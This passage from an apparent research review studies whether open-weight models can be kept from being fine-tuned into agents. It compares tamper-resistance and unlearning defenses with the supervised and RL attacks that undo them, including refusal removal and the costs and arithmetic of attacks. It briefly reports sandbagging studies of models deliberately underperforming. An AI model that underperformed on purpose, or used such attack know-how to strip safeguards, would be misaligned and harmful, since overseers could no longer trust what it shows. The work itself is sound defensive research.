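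One hint of slower recovery comes from a related area. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that unlearned programming topics, such as error handling, and then relearned them, in some cases by talking to an AI coach. The models improved but didn't fully return to their original level, and the shortfall was larger when they had unlearned more. The researchers wanted to imitate beginners, though, so they had no reason to look for the fastest way to restore the ability. The scores also covered choosing and explaining answers, which depends as much on knowing about programming as on being able to program.

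### From short answers to long tasks

Nearly all the models in these experiments are small, and the two most careful comparisons with a never-trained or from-scratch model used the smallest. The best evidence that suppression also fails in larger models comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability.) Training brought out hidden abilities in its password-locked models too, but the paper warns that such models may be easier to unlock than ones that hide an ability for reasons of their own. It tested the models only on questions with clear correct answers, not on open-ended tasks.

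Greenblatt and colleagues give a similar warning about their own work. The locks follow a simple rule, and the models were specially trained on each task before being locked, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to recover. They also didn't try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, so their results are best read as showing how little it takes to restore a skill when the suppression is undefended. Lee and colleagues' results with RepNoise suggest that this defense helps less than its inventors hoped, although their Korean and arithmetic results come from models of at most 300 million parameters.

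Task length is the more serious gap, because every skill in these experiments fits in a single answer, while an agent has to read results, notice errors and change its plan many times. If any error makes the task fail, a drop from 99 to 98 percent reliability per step cuts the share of fifty-step tasks that an agent finishes from about 61 to about 36 percent. So an attacker might restore each single-step skill almost completely and still have a poor agent. But the attacker could then keep training on more trajectories, starting from 98 percent reliability per step.

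## What changes when the attacker trains with rewards instead of examples?

Researchers tested most of the broken defenses by attacking them with supervised fine-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues treat as the standard relearning attack. But people who build agents rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It removes refusals at least as well as supervised fine-tuning does. It is much less reliable at restoring a many-step skill that the model almost never shows, because it can strengthen only behavior that appears in the model's own attempts. An attacker who wants to train an agent can usually get around that limit.

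### What a reward can reinforce

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ average over attempts y of (R(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives attempt y, and R(y) is the attempt's reward. The baseline b is usually the average reward, and ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. Attempts that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The update averages only over attempts the model produced, so a good answer it never gives has no effect on training.

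GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method of training with rewards, samples a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in safety training with pass-or-fail scores, where the models answered so consistently that the groups gradually lost the differences in reward that GRPO needs.

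Supervised training has no such problem. Take a single decision where the right action has probability p, and compare how hard each method pushes up the model's internal score for that action:

supervised push = 1 − p

average reinforcement push = p · (1 − p), with a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other

When the model produces a behavior with probability p = 0.5, supervised training pushes toward that behavior twice as strongly as reinforcement learning does, and at p = 0.001 it pushes a thousand times as strongly. Supervised training therefore pushes hardest on behavior that a safeguard has made rare, where reinforcement learning barely pushes at all.

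### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a model with a suppressed skill completes a task once in 1,000 tries. The chance that 3,000 tries all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Running 3,000 tries takes little compute if the task is short.

Now suppose the task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and any error makes the attempt fail. If errors are independent, the model succeeds about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). The table shows how quickly this rate changes with the reliability of each step, under the same assumption.

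| Success rate per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | Tries for a 95% chance of one 20-step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 3.1 million |
| 70% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 80% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 87 | 260 |
| 90% | 3 in 5 | 1 in 8 | 24 |

Even the top row might not stop a well-funded attacker. If each try cost one cent, 3.1 million tries would cost about $31,000. But a 40-step task with the same reliability per step would succeed about once in a trillion tries, which would cost about $10 billion, more than almost any attacker could afford.

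A single success also teaches the model little. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only about one in 250 groups of four attempts contains both a success and a failure. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO gives identical credit to every token in an attempt, so a lucky success reinforces its wasted steps as much as its decisive ones, and a long task has more of both.

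Partial rewards remove most of the difficulty. If the attacker rewards each completed step, half of the attempts pass the first one, and a group of eight attempts contains both passes and failures more than 99 percent of the time. Once the model has learned the first step, it reaches the second more often, and the same happens with later steps. Programming tasks suit this kind of reward because a grader can count how many tests pass.

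The attacker can also start with shorter tasks. If the model succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time, about 95 tries give it a 95 percent chance of completing a five-step task at least once. If practice on such tasks raises its success rate to 90 percent per step, and the improvement carries over to longer tasks, it will finish a 20-step task about one time in eight. A few demonstrations might be faster. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent per step cuts the number of tries needed for a 95 percent chance of completing a 20-step task at least once from 3.1 million to about 260.

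So suppressing a skill that takes many steps could hold against rewards if the grader sees only the final result, the task can't be cut into shorter ones, the attacker has no demonstrations, and the model is poor at the individual steps. Ordinary agentic work rarely meets even two of these conditions. The last is the hardest for the developer to meet, because people want a tool-like model for its skill at single steps. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right already finishes 36 percent of 20-step tasks if something keeps it going.

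The developer might instead train the model to stop after one step. If it stopped 99.9 percent of the time, the attacker would rarely have a continuation to reward. But the attacker can run the model in a scaffolding loop that prompts it for each next step, so every attempt includes continuations before training begins. A model could also deliberately avoid the rewarded behavior, leaving little to reinforce, but a developer would have to build in that tendency and make it last.

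### Recovering a locked skill from graded answers

Greenblatt and colleagues tested training with rewards on their password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. The attacker had no good demonstrations, only a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

One of their methods, expert iteration, alternates between sampling and supervised training. In each round, the model wrote one solution to each of 640 problems and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64, for a total of 32,000 graded solutions over fifty rounds. In the other main method, the model wrote two solutions per problem, and training favored the one with the higher score. Both methods recovered most of the locked performance in programming and in explaining faults in programs.

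Training with rewards worked less well in mathematics, where the model that the locked model imitated was so weak that few of the attempts were good solutions. This may hurt because of the selection rule. If 10 percent of 640 solutions are correct, the best 64, which become the training examples, are all correct. If only 1 percent are correct, about six of the 64 are correct and the other 58 are wrong answers picked at random. When the team locked a model into producing random tokens, training with rewards recovered nothing, as expected from the policy gradient.

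Rewards were therefore less reliable than good demonstrations, and where both worked, rewards needed far more samples. A single demonstration often unlocked programming, while the reward-based runs required grading tens of thousands of answers. The team also tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found it difficult to get working.

Supervised training on answers of middling quality, followed by training with rewards, often reached high scores in fewer steps than training with rewards alone. The supervised stage only had to make good answers frequent enough for rewards to reinforce them. Recordings of a mediocre agent are therefore good enough for an attacker to use in that stage.

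Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their locks may make exploration too easy. They had trained the weak model to imitate good answers, so even its poor attempts contained something that rewards could reinforce. If a developer suppressed agency more thoroughly, the model's attempts might contain nothing to reinforce.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

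The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. They then tried to raise its abilities in biology, training it with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, training it with a command-line terminal. The cybersecurity training used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a program or a file.

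The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity gains were small enough to be noise. On simulated networks, where the model had to chain many steps, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The fine-tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly every test, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group judged them below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas.

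Most of gpt-oss's cybersecurity failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, which have little to do with cybersecurity itself. Supervised training on successful runs from a stronger model didn't help either. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised, since the model had already been trained extensively on general agentic work.

The study confirms that training with rewards can remove a propensity such as refusal without damaging the model. It also suggests that adding a skill the model lacks is much harder than unlocking one it has. But it can't show how a model with suppressed agentic skills would respond, because the tested model's skills had not been suppressed, and results from a model near the limit of its abilities tell us little about one held below that limit. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why they may have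 underestimated what an attacker could do, including small training sets and simple scaffolding. The developer was also testing its own model before a release it wanted to make.

### Rewards against refusals

Researchers have tested refusals against reinforcement learning more than any other safeguard. Feng and colleagues, who developed the *Token Buncher* defense against this attack, first compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same harmful questions, using the same two processors for similar lengths of time. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column of scores is the percentage of harmful answers on a standard test, and the second is accuracy on school mathematics.

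| Attack | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 89.4 |
| Supervised, lowest learning rate | 30.0 | 87.6 |
| Supervised, 10 times higher | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 50 times higher | 68.1 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 89.2 |

Reinforcement learning removed more refusals than the supervised attack and left the model's mathematical ability intact, probably because the model trained on text in its own style. The supervised attack may look worse than it should, since the team tried only three learning rates for it. The wider search in *TamperBench* found settings that removed refusals from all 21 of its models with little loss of general ability.

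The same attack got past four defenses built to resist supervised fine-tuning, including RepNoise and Booster. All four lost their protection within 50 training steps. The RepNoise version of Qwen2.5-7B ultimately gave harmful answers 75.4 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the undefended model. The main comparison didn't include TAR or RMU.

Ordinary agentic training can do similar damage by accident. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters for answering harmless factual questions with a search tool. After training, the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But when a prompt made them search before they could refuse, the safety score of their search queries was up to 69.6 percent lower than that of the original models given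 the same prompt. The rewards had favored queries that closely matched the request, whatever the request was.

Yang and colleagues restored the lost safety by adding a penalty to the reward, but this only works if whoever trains the model chooses to add it. With rewards only for a correct final answer and for following the search format, their models explored well enough to improve at multi-step search within 200 training steps. The format reward is a partial reward, the kind that makes long tasks learnable, and the models could already write a sensible query before training.

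### Defenses that leave nothing to reward

Two defenses exploit a weakness of the policy gradient by making the model's answers to harmful requests so uniform that they all receive about the same reward.

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Cao (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give short refusals with no detail. Without this training, 50 steps of reward-based attack raised the harmfulness of their answers from 0–2 to 7–9 on a ten-point scale. With it, the score stayed at 2 or below for 200 steps. The attacks used new requests, but from the same two subjects the defense covered.

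Feng and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical basis. They proved that

size of the policy gradient ≤ C · √H

where H is the average entropy of the model's output and C is a constant. If the model always gives the same answer, H is zero and training stops. The bound falls slowly, though. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives 99.9 percent to the first has 0.008. The entropy is about 88 times smaller, but the bound is only about nine times smaller. A small remainder of variety may be enough for a patient attacker, and when the team simply minimised entropy on a set of harmful requests, the attack still largely worked.

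*Token Buncher* therefore rewards low entropy during reinforcement learning, which covers more kinds of request. It also adds a little random noise to the probabilities of the model's least likely words. An attack that raises the probability of unlikely words then amplifies the noise and produces gibberish. Harmful answers stayed below 2 percent under four reinforcement learning algorithms, and a 500-step attack did no better.

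In its inventors' own tests, the defense weakened somewhat when the attacker used requests unlike those in the developer's training set, such as role-play, and harmful answers rose to about 14 percent. Supervised training before the reward training also brought harmful behavior back, though it damaged the model's general abilities. We would expect this from comparing the two kinds of training, since examples can raise the probability of an answer that the model never gives.

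Neither defense would carry over easily to agentic training, because both act on harmful requests and someone training an agent mostly uses ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues considered it a success that their defended model learned mathematics from rewards at the normal rate.

### Which failures carry over

Safeguards on propensities clearly also fail when the attacker trains with rewards, as several teams have found in direct tests. If agency in a capable model is mostly a habit of continuing, this evidence matters most, and it is bad for the developer.

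Suppressed skills also come back under reward training, as long as the model sometimes succeeds or the attacker has a few passable demonstrations. The evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models on tasks that take a single answer. Nobody appears to have suppressed a skill that takes many steps and then tried to recover it with rewards alone, which is the one case where the arithmetic favors the developer. An attacker has little reason to use only rewards, so a defense that passed such a test would still have to resist supervised training.

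It is also unknown how RMU and TAR would hold up if an attacker rewarded correct answers about biology. That gap matters less for agents than it seems, because rewards are better suited to training agents than to recovering hazardous facts. An attacker can check that a program runs or a booking went through without knowing how to do either, but can't grade answers about a hazardous fact without already knowing it or having some way to test it.

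## How does agency differ from a body of facts as a thing to remove?

Agency is easier than facts for an attacker to check. It also differs in what the developer would have to list for removal, how easily an attacker can get training data, how much fine-tuning the developer wants to allow, and how much of the missing ability can come from outside the weights. All four of these differences mostly favor the attacker. The developer's best hope is that the ability to keep going through a long task can be separated from the ability to do short ones.

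### Listing what to remove

Hazardous biology has a recognisable vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to help filter hazardous biology out of the data on which they trained language models from scratch. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. About 92 percent of the documents had fewer than two, so a crude word list was enough to separate most text from the target. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

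A list of words would not identify agency. An agent fixing a bug reads the bug report, opens a file, finds the mistake, writes a correction, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. A user might ask a tool-like model to do any one of these steps, so only chaining them together sets the agent apart.

A short calculation shows why this overlap is a problem. Let g_f be the gradient of the training loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on the retain set. Unlearning by gradient ascent adds η · g_f to the weights, where η is a small number. The loss on the retain set then changes by about

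change in retain loss ≈ η · ‖g_f‖ · ‖g_r‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the two sets rely on unrelated parts of the model, cos φ is near 0 and the step does little harm. If the same weights serve both, cos φ is near 1, and each step that damages the forget set damages the retain set too. The developer can subtract the shared part from every update, but that leaves only a fraction √(1 − cos² φ) of its length. At cos φ = 0.5 the fraction is 87 percent, and at 0.95 it is 31 percent. The formula holds only for small steps, and nobody appears to have measured the angle between agentic data and single-task data. It's hard to see how it could be close to a right angle, though, when the agentic data consists of single tasks in a row.

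### What removing biology cost

Even removing biology knowledge in a way that resisted tampering reduced the model's general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR lowered scores on MMLU questions from other subjects by 10.6 points on average across the three hazardous subjects. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on both published versions of the biology model, and the table gives the scores as percentages.

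| Test | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |

Qi and colleagues found that the collapse came from the model producing nonsensical output on many of these tests. The problem probably didn't show up on MMLU because that test only requires choosing among four letters, whereas a mathematics problem or a program needs a long, coherent answer. A developer of a tool-like model would care most about the bottom four rows.

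The protection seems to have caused more of this damage than the removal did. RMU, which removes biology without protecting the removal, lowered the same model's general knowledge score by only 1.5 points in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. Overlap doesn't explain the damage, since biology and school mathematics have little in common. A safeguard against agentic training would need similar protection and would also face the overlap that biology mostly avoids.

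The two versions of TAR suggest that removing hazardous knowledge can damage harmless knowledge that overlaps with it. The first version, whose retain set contained biology text by mistake, leaked hazardous knowledge in chat format, and the corrected version didn't. Qi and colleagues asked both versions 100 harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how hard they were for an older model, GPT-2, to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each token was about as hard as guessing among four equally likely ones. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first version of TAR 5.0 and the corrected version 16.4, with many garbled answers.

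Including the neighbouring subject in the retain set let hazardous knowledge leak through, while leaving it out damaged the model's knowledge of that subject. A developer can accept a model that is poor at microbiology, but the abilities closest to agency are coding, planning and following instructions, and a model without them has little use. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using RMU to scramble multiplication and division similarly removed much of the model's ability to add and subtract.

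Other damage may be harder to notice. After TAR, the biology model complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to biology. Its compliance on one test rose from 4.3 percent to 29.9 percent in the first version and 18.8 percent in the corrected one, possibly because the new training overwrote its refusals. General abilities also tend to decline together. In *TamperBench*, when tampering lowered a model's score on a hard general exam by at least 10 percent, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. These figures measure damage from attacks, but they give a developer little reason to expect that damage from a defense would be limited to one ability.

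### Could a developer remove persistence alone?

Persistence is plausibly a distinct ability. A model that writes one function never has to keep track of what it tried forty steps earlier, notice that its plan no longer makes sense, or decide whether an obstacle is worth another attempt. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss fit this view, since most of the model's failures at hacking challenges came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon.

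A developer could try to isolate persistence by putting whole trajectories in the forget set and the same steps, as separate requests, in the retain set. The sets would then differ only in whether the steps are chained, and unlearning might be able to target that difference alone.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* offers some evidence that training can make fine distinctions in how an agent behaves. Its reinforcement learning discouraged an agent from looking up certain people but left other tool use mostly unchanged. On 40 tasks with tools not included in the training, such as an airline-booking interface, the agent succeeded on 37 before the training and 35 afterwards. But the training distinguished between topics, which differ in vocabulary, and the paper notes that its tests don't establish how well the agent would do in long or open-ended work.

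Separability would also help the attacker. If persistence is a small, distinct component, a developer can remove it easily, but the attacker probably has little to put back. Persistence that runs through planning, reading and coding would leave the attacker more to restore, but removing it would ruin the tool. A developer would need a component that is easy to cut out and hard to relearn. One could exist, because some things that take a long time to learn occupy little of a model, but nobody appears to have looked for one in agents.

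### Getting the training data

Safeguards against hazardous knowledge benefit somewhat from its scarcity. O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power won't stop an attacker, but they expect data to be the bottleneck. Their longest attacks trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two data-center chips. If such a chip rents for $4 an hour, one attack costs about $136. By contrast, the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Dangerous training data would take rarer expertise to produce. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody knows how good the data must be for an attack to work.

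Agentic data has no such protection. People routinely run agents for ordinary reasons, and each run leaves a record that can serve as a training example. In programming and much office work, a program can check whether the run succeeded, so nobody needs expert knowledge to sort the good examples from the bad. If one attempt costs a dollar and half of the attempts succeed, a thousand successful trajectories would cost $2,000, about a hundredth of what WMDP cost. Gathering them wouldn't attract attention, since they look like the logs of any company that uses agents.

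Training on such data can also take little compute, at least for small models. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* used 128 steps of reinforcement learning to change how a 4-billion-parameter model used its tools. The training took about two hours on a server with four gaming graphics cards. A second small model graded the trajectories. To keep ordinary tool use intact, the team wrote 80 practice tasks for eight simple tools, including a calendar and a database of retail orders, with answers that a program could compute. The team wanted to restrain an agent, but the same procedure of sampling trajectories, scoring them and updating the weights would work with a reward for finishing tasks.

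Two hours is a low estimate for building a strong agent, because the model in that experiment could already call tools and the tasks were short. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget in the millions of dollars for an attacker trying to get the most out of gpt-oss. Good data is also scarce for projects that would take a person weeks, because few agents can complete them. A safeguard might hold longer against training for such projects, but that would delay only the most capable agents, and most of the work people expect of an autonomous agent is far less demanding. Of the four differences, this one favors the attacker most clearly.

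### Letting customers fine-tune

TAR's biology-protected model could still learn economics, and its developers could define what was allowed as every MMLU subject except the hazardous one. A safeguard against agentic training would have to allow all customization except agency, and that boundary is much less clear. A hospital's summariser is plainly a tool, but a bank might want an assistant that looks up an account and then answers a question about it, which takes two steps. A software company might want a model that writes a function, runs the tests and corrects its mistakes once or twice. Few developers would want to block either of these, yet both are short versions of what the safeguard is supposed to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues warn that drawing such boundaries usually creates grey areas that people can exploit, even for biology.

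The mathematics of supervised training makes the boundary harder still to defend. Take a trajectory in which the model receives a task x, performs actions a₁ to aₙ, and sees a result o after each one. The training loss on the whole trajectory is

loss = −log p(a₁ | x) − log p(a₂ | x, a₁, o₁) − … − log p(aₙ | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)

Each term in the trajectory's loss is the loss on a single step, given everything that came before. Training on the trajectory therefore amounts to training on n separate examples, each with a prompt and one correct action. If the model can learn any single step at the normal rate, it can learn the trajectory too.

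The only feature of agentic training that a developer could target is the history in the prompt, which grows with each step. A defense could try to slow learning whenever the prompt looks like an agent's transcript, but it would have to avoid slowing customers' training on long conversations and documents. Many agents also work from a short summary of their progress, so a long history isn't essential to agency.

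Someone who teaches a model to read error messages, choose the next action and write plans has taught it most of what an agent does, and an ordinary customer might want any of those lessons. Biology can't be split up this way, because teaching a model economics, law and school chemistry doesn't give it a virologist's knowledge.

The developer could give up on selective protection and block all fine-tuning, as SpecDef does for anyone who doesn't know how to undo the block. That might suit a developer who wants the model used as released, but customers would lose one of the main reasons for choosing open weights, and many would presumably pick another model.

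### Supplying the ability from outside

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models, which had resisted long fine-tuning, did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented most of this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

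Tools can fetch the documents automatically. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* tested this on questions about famous people and the *Harry Potter* books, before and after unlearning with NPO. Higher scores mean the model revealed more of the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

| Model and subject | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools |
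|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, people | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, people | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, people | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, books | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

Unlearning halved Qwen3-8B's score on famous people, but with tools the unlearned model did about as well as the original. Training an agent not to look things up helped, but telling the trained Qwen3-4B agent to search before answering partly undid the training, raising its score from 47.5 to 59.6.

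In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect. They applied three unlearning methods to each of two 8-billion-parameter models, then gave the six resulting models a tool for searching local files about TOFU's invented authors. Every score fell, with the average dropping from 29.7 to 12.9 on facts to forget and from 34.9 to 17.3 on facts to keep.

These results are weak evidence on whether tools bring forgotten facts back. The Qwen models often returned an empty answer, in up to 58 percent of cases. The paper also describes the search files inconsistently. According to one caption, they never held the forgotten facts, but according to the main text, there were files on all 200 authors. The drop on facts the models were meant to keep is easier to interpret, and suggests that a tool doesn't help a model that uses it badly.

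A program can supply information that a weakened model fails to retrieve itself. When the system placed stored notes directly in the prompt, so that the models didn't have to search, their average score on facts to keep rose from 34.9 to 56.8. With both notes and search available, one of the Qwen models almost never called the search tool, yet its score rose from 19.1 to 63.0 on facts to keep and from 16.8 to 36.9 on facts to forget.

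### A program that loops and plans

Agency would be supplied from outside the model by scaffolding that keeps prompting it for the next step. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* comes closest to testing this, because it ran the unlearned Qwen3-4B inside the agent software with the tools switched off. The software alone raised the score by 1.2 points, and the tools then added 22.8. This is weaker evidence about agency than it seems, since a question about Stephen King takes only one or two lookups and repeated prompting can add very little.

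On longer tasks, a program could supply several parts of agency. Persistence is the easiest, because a simple loop can keep prompting the model until a test passes. The program can also store notes and put the relevant ones in each prompt. This kind of help raised scores for Lin and colleagues' models. To get a plan, the program can ask the model an ordinary question about what steps a task requires, or a person can write the plan once and reuse it.

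It can also retry. If the model gets a step right with probability p, and the program can check each attempt and allow up to r of them, then

chance of completing the step = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

With p = 0.7 and a single attempt per step, the model finishes a 20-step task about once in 1,250 tries. With up to three attempts per step it finishes 58 percent of the time, and with up to five, 95 percent. This assumes that the program can detect and reverse each error, and that the attempts are independent. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, and many tasks, such as negotiating or doing research, have no quick check for each step. The assumptions are closer to the truth in programming, where tests are easy to run and bad changes are easy to reverse.

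A program can't make the model better at a step that it always gets wrong, so the method works best with a model that is already good at single tasks, which is what the developer wants to release. Another model could plan and check the work while the tool-like model does the difficult steps, and open-weight models with extensive agentic training, such as gpt-oss, are already available for this. An attacker would use this arrangement only if the tool-like model were better at those steps than the other model, which is also when the safeguard matters most.

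Someone who has the weights can also tamper with a model without training it, for example by changing its activations while it runs, so a safeguard would have to survive that too.

O'Brien and colleagues are reassured that when a model retrieves hazardous information that is easy to search for, it adds little to what people could already do themselves. This reassurance doesn't carry over to agency, because people use an agent to avoid running each step themselves, and a program that calls the model in a loop also does that for them.

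Nobody appears to have measured how well a tool-like model performs as an agent inside a well-built loop, compared with the same model after agentic training. That difference is the most that resistance to training can prevent. If it is small, as it may be for a strong model on tasks that are easy to check, even a perfect defense against training would change little. The defense would matter more on long tasks with no checks along the way, where the loop has no signal for when to retry and the model has to detect its own mistakes.

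## Which defenses have lasted longest, and would their methods work for agency?

Defenses whose inventors claimed resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning have mostly lasted a few hundred when outsiders tested them. Two approaches have done better, at least in their inventors' own tests. One keeps the unwanted subject out of the original training data, and the other damages a model's weights and then rebuilds its behavior. Both produce a model close to one that never learned the material. That probably explains why they last, but it suggests they would do little against agentic training, because an ordinary model that has had no agentic training can still be trained to be an agent.

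### Claims and outside tests

The review by Casper and colleagues compares how long defenses were claimed to last with how long they lasted in outside tests, but it counts the claims in training examples and the outside results in steps. Part of the gap comes from this difference in units. With 16 examples in each step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than the review's wording supports.

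TAR's inventors claimed it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Rosati and colleagues got past it in as few as 66. Casper and colleagues add that defenses that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses to four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The team measured harmfulness (on a scale from 0 to 1) and general ability at 21 points during each run.

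All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Even a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 would count, but the average rise was 0.372. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models' harmfulness scores finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's. But a defense called VAA kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the harmful behavior came back only as the model lost general ability.

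Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each makes narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect against small changes to the weights, and some against a short simulated attack. Others scramble the model's activations on harmful text or make harmful training spoil the model. The developer must choose one of these defenses before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train.

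### Leaving biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out hazardous biology. For the first 500 billion tokens, the filter dropped every document flagged by a word list. The last 50 billion tokens contained a larger share of scientific and instructional text, and the researchers tried two filters on them. The stronger filter again dropped every flagged document, while the weaker one used a small classifier to keep those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

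The team also revised the test, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the standard WMDP biology questions right. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also used a second version that doesn't show the model the options and measures the probability it assigns to each answer.

The attacks trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text for 10,000 steps, twice with LoRA and twice adjusting all the weights. The models resisted substantially throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report that they were more than ten times as durable as the best defenses that developers add after the original training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

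The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But none of these tests involves writing a program or carrying out a task, and the team skipped the training that would have made the models usable as chatbots or agents, so the results don't show how filtering affects an agent's skills.

The 10,000-step figure also needs an independent check. All four runs used the same learning rate, and RMU and RepNoise had looked durable at one learning rate but failed at another. A filtered model should be less vulnerable to this because it has no suppressed biology knowledge to recover, but it might still learn faster at a different setting. The attack used only about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. The models were also weak for their size, since the team stopped training once the unfiltered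 one passed 50 percent on WMDP. Casper and colleagues note that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering.

### Damaging the weights and rebuilding the behavior

A developer can't filter out unwanted material after training a model on it. Lee and colleagues found that a suppressed ability remains in the original model's weights, but a fresh model trained to copy the suppressed model's outputs doesn't acquire it. Training the fresh model takes about as much compute as training the original, so they looked for a method that takes less.

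Their method is called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer suppresses the ability with an ordinary unlearning method, makes a damaged copy of the result, and trains the damaged copy to give the same outputs as the undamaged one. The damage follows this formula:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ_unlearned is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.30, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.30, or about 0.22. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both 1 the copy starts from scratch. β mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

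To compare settings, the team measured how far each one closed the gap between plain unlearning and perfect filtering:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearning) / (P_filtering − P_unlearning)

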